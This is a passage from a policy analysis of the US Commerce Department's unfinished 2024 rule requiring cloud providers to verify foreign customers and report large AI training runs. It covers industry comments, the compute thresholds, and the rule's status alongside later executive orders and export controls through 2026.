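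The exceptions to the ban weaken the objection somewhat. According to FindLaw, they allow disclosure through the Act's own legal procedures, with the customer's "lawful consent", or when disclosure is necessary to provide the service or protect the provider's rights or property. Voci and Roberti mention consent, but they do not consider that a provider could make it a contractual condition of renting large numbers of AI chips. A court might not accept consent that the government had in effect required, and customers with existing contracts could refuse. The conflict with the Act does not necessarily rule out reports, but the Department would have to resolve it before it could safely demand them.

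BSA suggests another solution: foreign customers would report their own computing use to the government, and providers would only check that they had done so. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition would let providers rely on customers' statements about whether their models meet the conditions, so a customer could avoid a report by lying. BSA's version is better because a provider can see when a customer is using a very large amount of computing and can ask for proof that the customer has reported it.

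The second objection is that providers do not have much of the required information. The Chamber says providers have no direct access to customers' training or cybersecurity practices. SIIA says a provider can normally see only how much computing a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure, and BSA adds that contracts and some local laws restrict access to customers' data. The "knowledge" standard would excuse a provider that had no reason to suspect a training run. Once it knew of one, however, it would have to complete the whole form and certify that the answers were true and complete. It would therefore have to question its customers about their security failures, with no reliable way to check the answers. The Chamber proposes that providers report only the amount of computing and the type of infrastructure, which they can observe.

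The Chamber also calls the definitions too broad, and the phrase "could result" supports that criticism. SIIA points out that almost any purchase of computing could eventually lead to the training of a large model. SIIA would limit reports to use that does result in such training. This would make the reporting duty clearer but might delay some reports until the training was under way or finished.

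The Chamber also predicts that the reports would damage trust in American providers, alienate allies and send customers to foreign competitors. Feldgoise and Dohmen share this concern, which gives it more weight because they support the identity checks that the Chamber opposes. They expect allied governments to worry about the privacy and intellectual property of their own AI companies.

To reduce the damage, the Chamber would limit the reports to customers based in specific countries of concern. This limit is easier to defend for reports than for identity checks, because a customer that wants tens of thousands of AI chips has to negotiate a very large contract and would find it harder to hide where it is based than someone renting a single server. A front company could still hide this, so providers would need to check who owns the customer.

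### The Chamber's test for large training runs

In place of the Department's undefined threshold, Voci and Roberti propose three conditions. A provider would report a foreign customer only if it used:

1. a specific amount of computing, such as 10^26 floating-point operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros);
2. chips in category 3A090.a of the US export control list, which covers the most powerful AI chips;
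3. that amount within a limited period, such as three months, to train a model.

BSA also recommends a threshold of 10^26 operations, which it takes from EO 14110. The Chamber adds the time limit because providers cannot easily tell training from other work. Without the time limit, a customer that used its chips for other work would eventually cross the threshold.

The effect depends on chip speed. The table is based on each chip performing 4×10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip in 2024.

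| Number of chips | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 9.3×10^24 | More than two and a half years |
| 25,000 | 7.8×10^25 | 116 days |
| 32,150 | 1.0×10^26 | 90 days |

The first row shows why the Chamber wanted a time limit. Without one, a foreign bank that ran 3,000 chips for years to detect fraud or answer customers would eventually count under the test as the developer of a giant model.

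The second row shows the weakness of a three-month limit. A developer that ran 25,000 chips for four months would pass 10^26 operations but would not meet the test, because it would never reach that total within any three months. A six-month limit would cover any customer running about 16,000 chips or more throughout the period, and would still exclude the bank.

Feldgoise and Dohmen warn that a developer may also be able to split a training run across several providers so that none of them sees enough computing to report. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a paper from the AI policy research organization GovAI, recommends that the government monitor use below the threshold for signs of such splitting. The restriction to 3A090.a chips leaves another gap, because a developer could use a larger number of slower chips.

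A threshold based on computing power also measures danger only indirectly. BSA, which supports one, concedes that it would miss powerful smaller models and might catch large workloads unrelated to training. In October 2024, when the Department was considering a separate reporting rule for AI developers, ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) called computing power "a poor measure of AI model risk" and recommended thresholds based on performance.

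A model's performance is closer to what the government wants to know, but cloud providers can't test models they have no access to, and nobody can test a model before it exists. Feldgoise and Dohmen conclude that a computing threshold is imperfect but probably the best option. They add that the Department would have to keep revising it, since developers have strong incentives to train models with less computing. If developers succeed, a permanent threshold of 10^26 operations would miss a growing number of capable models.

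### Splitting the rule in two

BSA and SIIA joined the Chamber in asking for separate rulemakings on the identity checks and the AI reports. BSA argued that the two orders have different aims, since EO 13984 is about the misuse of cloud services while the AI reports would mostly concern legitimate customers. SIIA added that the identity checks had already been through a round of public comments and the NSTAC study, while the thinking on AI reports was much less developed.

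The missing threshold supports SIIA's point, because companies could not comment usefully on a duty whose scope the Department had not decided. With separate rules, the identity checks also would not have depended on EO 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Separate rules would have required some extra coordination, since both parts rely on the same definitions and require much of the same customer information.

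Feldgoise and Dohmen also wanted to separate the identity checks from the AI reports. They advised the Department to go ahead with the checks, which the Chamber hoped to drop or narrow, and to delay the reports until allies had adopted matching rules. Otherwise, they warned, developers could avoid the reports by moving to foreign providers.

They also asked the Department to explain why it wanted to monitor the training of models but not their use. Criminals can download a large model instead of training one, and Feldgoise and Dohmen cite a report that some had already used Llama 2, a freely available model from Meta. Reporting foreign training runs would not have revealed these criminals.

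## What became of the rule

As of December 2026, the Department has not finalized the rule and does not appear to have formally withdrawn it. There is no sign of either action in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. No provider has had to verify a foreign customer or file an AI training report because of the proposal.

The Department could in principle still finalize the proposed rule, which has no legal force until then, because proposed rules don't expire. But it would be relying on comments and cost figures from early 2024, and would probably have to consult the public again.

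### The rule disappears from the agenda

Federal agencies regularly publish an agenda of the regulations they are working on. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations*, an agency expects to issue rules at the "final rule stage" within 12 months, "long-term" rules are further off, and "completed" rules include those the agency has withdrawn.

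The Department listed the cloud rule at the final rule stage in its fall 2024 agenda, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). Eight months after the comment period closed, it still planned to finish the rule. But the rule was not among the four BIS rules that the Department named as most important in that season's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*. One of those dealt with connected vehicles, one with machines for making peptides, and two with exports to foreign military, intelligence and security bodies.

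The cloud rule does not appear in three later summaries of the Commerce Department's regulatory agenda. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) gives highlights of the spring 2025 agenda. *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, sorts rules from the same agenda into pending, completed and withdrawn. The firm's summary of the next agenda, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, also includes long-term rules.

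These summaries are limited evidence, because the firm selects rules that affect international trade and might have left out a cybersecurity rule for that reason. The Department's official list of priorities for 2026 is short and names three BIS actions, on AI exports, copper tariffs and drones.

Two policy trackers still list the rule as unfinished. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no event after 29 April 2024 and lists the status as "processing consultation". AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) lists it as proposed, based on a copy from March 2025. A quiet withdrawal might not appear in either tracker.

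The Department most likely stopped work on the rule without announcing a decision. For providers, this has the same immediate effect as a withdrawal but gives them less certainty, because after a withdrawal the Department would have to start again with a new proposal.

The Department's agendas also listed a proposal with a similar name that can be confused with this one. It was about cloud computing products and services sold by companies tied to foreign adversaries, whereas the identity checks were about foreign buyers.

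### One order revoked, one still in force

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump revoked EO 14110 through EO 14148. This removed the presidential instruction behind both the AI training reports and the identity checks by foreign resellers.

The Department might try to base either requirement on EO 13984 instead. This would be difficult for the AI reports, because EO 13984 targets misuse of cloud services. The identity checks for US providers, the exemption for abuse deterrence programs and the special measures all come from EO 13984, so the revocation did not affect their legal basis.

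EO 13984 is still in force, as the renewals of a national emergency show. Barack Obama declared the emergency over foreign cyberattacks in April 2015, and it ends unless the president renews it each year. The renewals matter because the identity checks and their penalties depend on the president's emergency powers. *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (Trump, 2025) and *Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (Trump, 2026) both list EO 13984 among the steps taken under the emergency. Both describe EO 14110, but not EO 13984, as revoked.

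The Chamber had asked the government to revise or rescind EO 13984, but Trump has done neither. His June 2025 cybersecurity order, EO 14306, amended two related orders but left EO 13984 unchanged. Trump had issued EO 13984 himself, which may have made him less inclined to revoke it than one of Biden's orders.

EO 13984 set a deadline for proposing the regulations but none for completing them, so leaving the order in place does not force the Department to act.

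### Export controls on computing power

Since January 2025 the government has dealt with foreign use of American computing power mostly through export controls, which restrict who may receive certain goods and technology. These controls cover advanced chips and AI, so they do little about the problem that prompted EO 13984, hackers renting ordinary servers.

Five days before Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced AI models. It also applied to cloud companies. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces a new "red flag" for IaaS providers, which BIS added to its existing know-your-customer guidance for exporters. A company that notices a red flag should ask more questions before going ahead with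 a transaction. This duty was much lighter than the identity checks proposed in 2024.

The Trump administration stopped the rule two days before companies had to comply with its main requirements. On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes.

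The formal rescission took much longer. BIS sent a rule on the subject to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). At that point the Department had given up the AI Diffusion Rule in practice but had not formally removed it. The cloud proposal was in much the same position, except that BIS had not announced a decision on it.

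The National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* concluded that, after an official rescission, no US export control would restrict providing cloud computing through IaaS. Exporters would still need permission to ship certain chips abroad, but a company that already owned such chips could rent them out.

However, in guidance issued alongside the May 2025 announcement, BIS warned that a company might need a licence if it knew its chips or services would help train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China and certain other countries. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* describes a quiet expansion of "catch-all" controls involving IaaS providers. These controls depend on how an item will be used, so they can apply even when the item would not normally need a licence.

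The guidance also recommended that sellers of advanced chips:

- check when a customer was incorporated, its address and how it will use the chips;
- tell customers that moving the chips to certain places would require a licence;
- ask for a signed statement of the intended use;
- ask the data centre for a written attestation, and assess whether it can run the equipment.

This is a form of KYC for chip buyers, but it is only a recommendation. The licence requirement applies only if a company knows of a prohibited use. The AI training reports would not have depended on suspicion, so the government would have learned about many more training runs.

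In January 2026, the administration relaxed its controls on some advanced chips. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* explains that BIS moved from presuming it would refuse a licence to deciding case by case, provided exporters meet security, testing and production criteria. Any checks those criteria involve are conditions for exporting chips and do not create a general duty for American providers to verify foreigners who rent machines in the United States.

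In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring foreigners' remote use of controlled technology under export control law. The bill would let the Department require licences for such use, whereas the proposed rule would make providers verify all their foreign customers.

The Department's position on remote access has become less clear. Mayer Brown (2026) analysed a letter in which the Department treated remote access to an AI model as a "release" subject to export controls. Customers with such access send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines. The firm points out that the Department had consistently held that remote use of cloud software was not an export unless technology or source code changed hands. Three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, support that earlier view and were still on the bureau's website.

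The letter was about AI models, but if the Department extended the same reasoning to rented computing, providers would have to find out who their customers were and where they were based to know whether they needed a licence. Many of the checks the Chamber opposed could then return even if the 2024 rule is never finalized.

### The Chamber's letter on AI developers

Later in 2024, the Chamber took a milder position on another BIS reporting proposal. The proposal would have required companies developing the most advanced AI models, or running very large computing clusters, to report to BIS every quarter on their own work rather than on their customers.

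In its response of 11 October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked BIS to require the reports annually instead of quarterly, and to clarify whether a company would have to report the same cluster repeatedly. It also asked BIS to keep the reports confidential and exempt them from freedom of information requests, but it did not ask BIS to drop the reporting requirement.

BIS had estimated that the reports would take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. The Chamber worked this out as 333 hours per company, or about 83 hours for each quarterly report. After surveying its members, it said the estimate was too low because a report would need input from computing, modelling, testing, business and legal teams. As in its April letter, it offered no figure of its own. Annual reports would save companies work, but the government might learn of a new cluster many months after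 a company planned or built it.

This proposal also came from EO 14110, yet the Department still listed it at the final rule stage in the spring 2025 agenda, after Trump had revoked the order. Because the revocation did not automatically remove such rules from the agenda, it is harder to attribute the cloud rule's disappearance to the revocation alone. An agenda can, however, contain rules that nobody is working on any more.

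The Chamber does not appear to have made another public filing on cloud identity checks since April 2024. It had little reason to, because there was no new proposal to comment on.

### How much the Chamber's letter mattered

The Chamber's members have avoided the costs it warned about, but the government has adopted few of its actual recommendations.

| The Chamber's request | Position in December 2026 |
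|---|---|
| Revise or rescind EO 13984 | Still in force and unrevised |
| Write separate rules for the two orders | No separate rules; Trump revoked EO 14110 |
| Go ahead with the abuse deterrence program, with clearer standards | Never set up |
| Drop or narrow the identity checks | Never took effect, but not formally dropped |
| Apply lighter duties to small providers and exempt allied countries | Never decided |
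| Cut back the AI training reports | Never took effect; the order behind them is gone |

The letter does not seem to have persuaded the Biden administration to abandon the rule, since the Department still planned to issue it at the end of 2024. *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, by the law firm Akin, reported that some commenters wanted the Department to abandon the disclosure requirements and others wanted a narrower rule, but it still anticipated a final rule with new obligations for providers. The comments may have slowed the Department enough that it did not issue the rule before the administration changed, but there is no direct evidence of this.

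Even if the comments delayed the rule, the Chamber was one of many organizations making similar arguments. In CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), several trade associations told the Department that the identity checks would "do little" for national security. Microsoft and Google Cloud asked the Department to walk the proposal back, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for ‘risk-based approach’ to prevent abuse* (2024). As providers, both could describe their existing defences in more detail than the Chamber did.

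An agency normally responds to the main comments when it publishes a final rule. Because the Department never published one, it has not explained which arguments it accepted.

The Trump administration also had its own reasons to lose interest in the rule. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan calls for exporting American AI hardware, models and software to countries willing to join an American-led alliance, as Miller & Chevalier notes. Identity checks that discouraged foreign customers would have worked against that aim. The Chamber had made a similar argument about competitiveness, but the administration could easily have reached this view independently.
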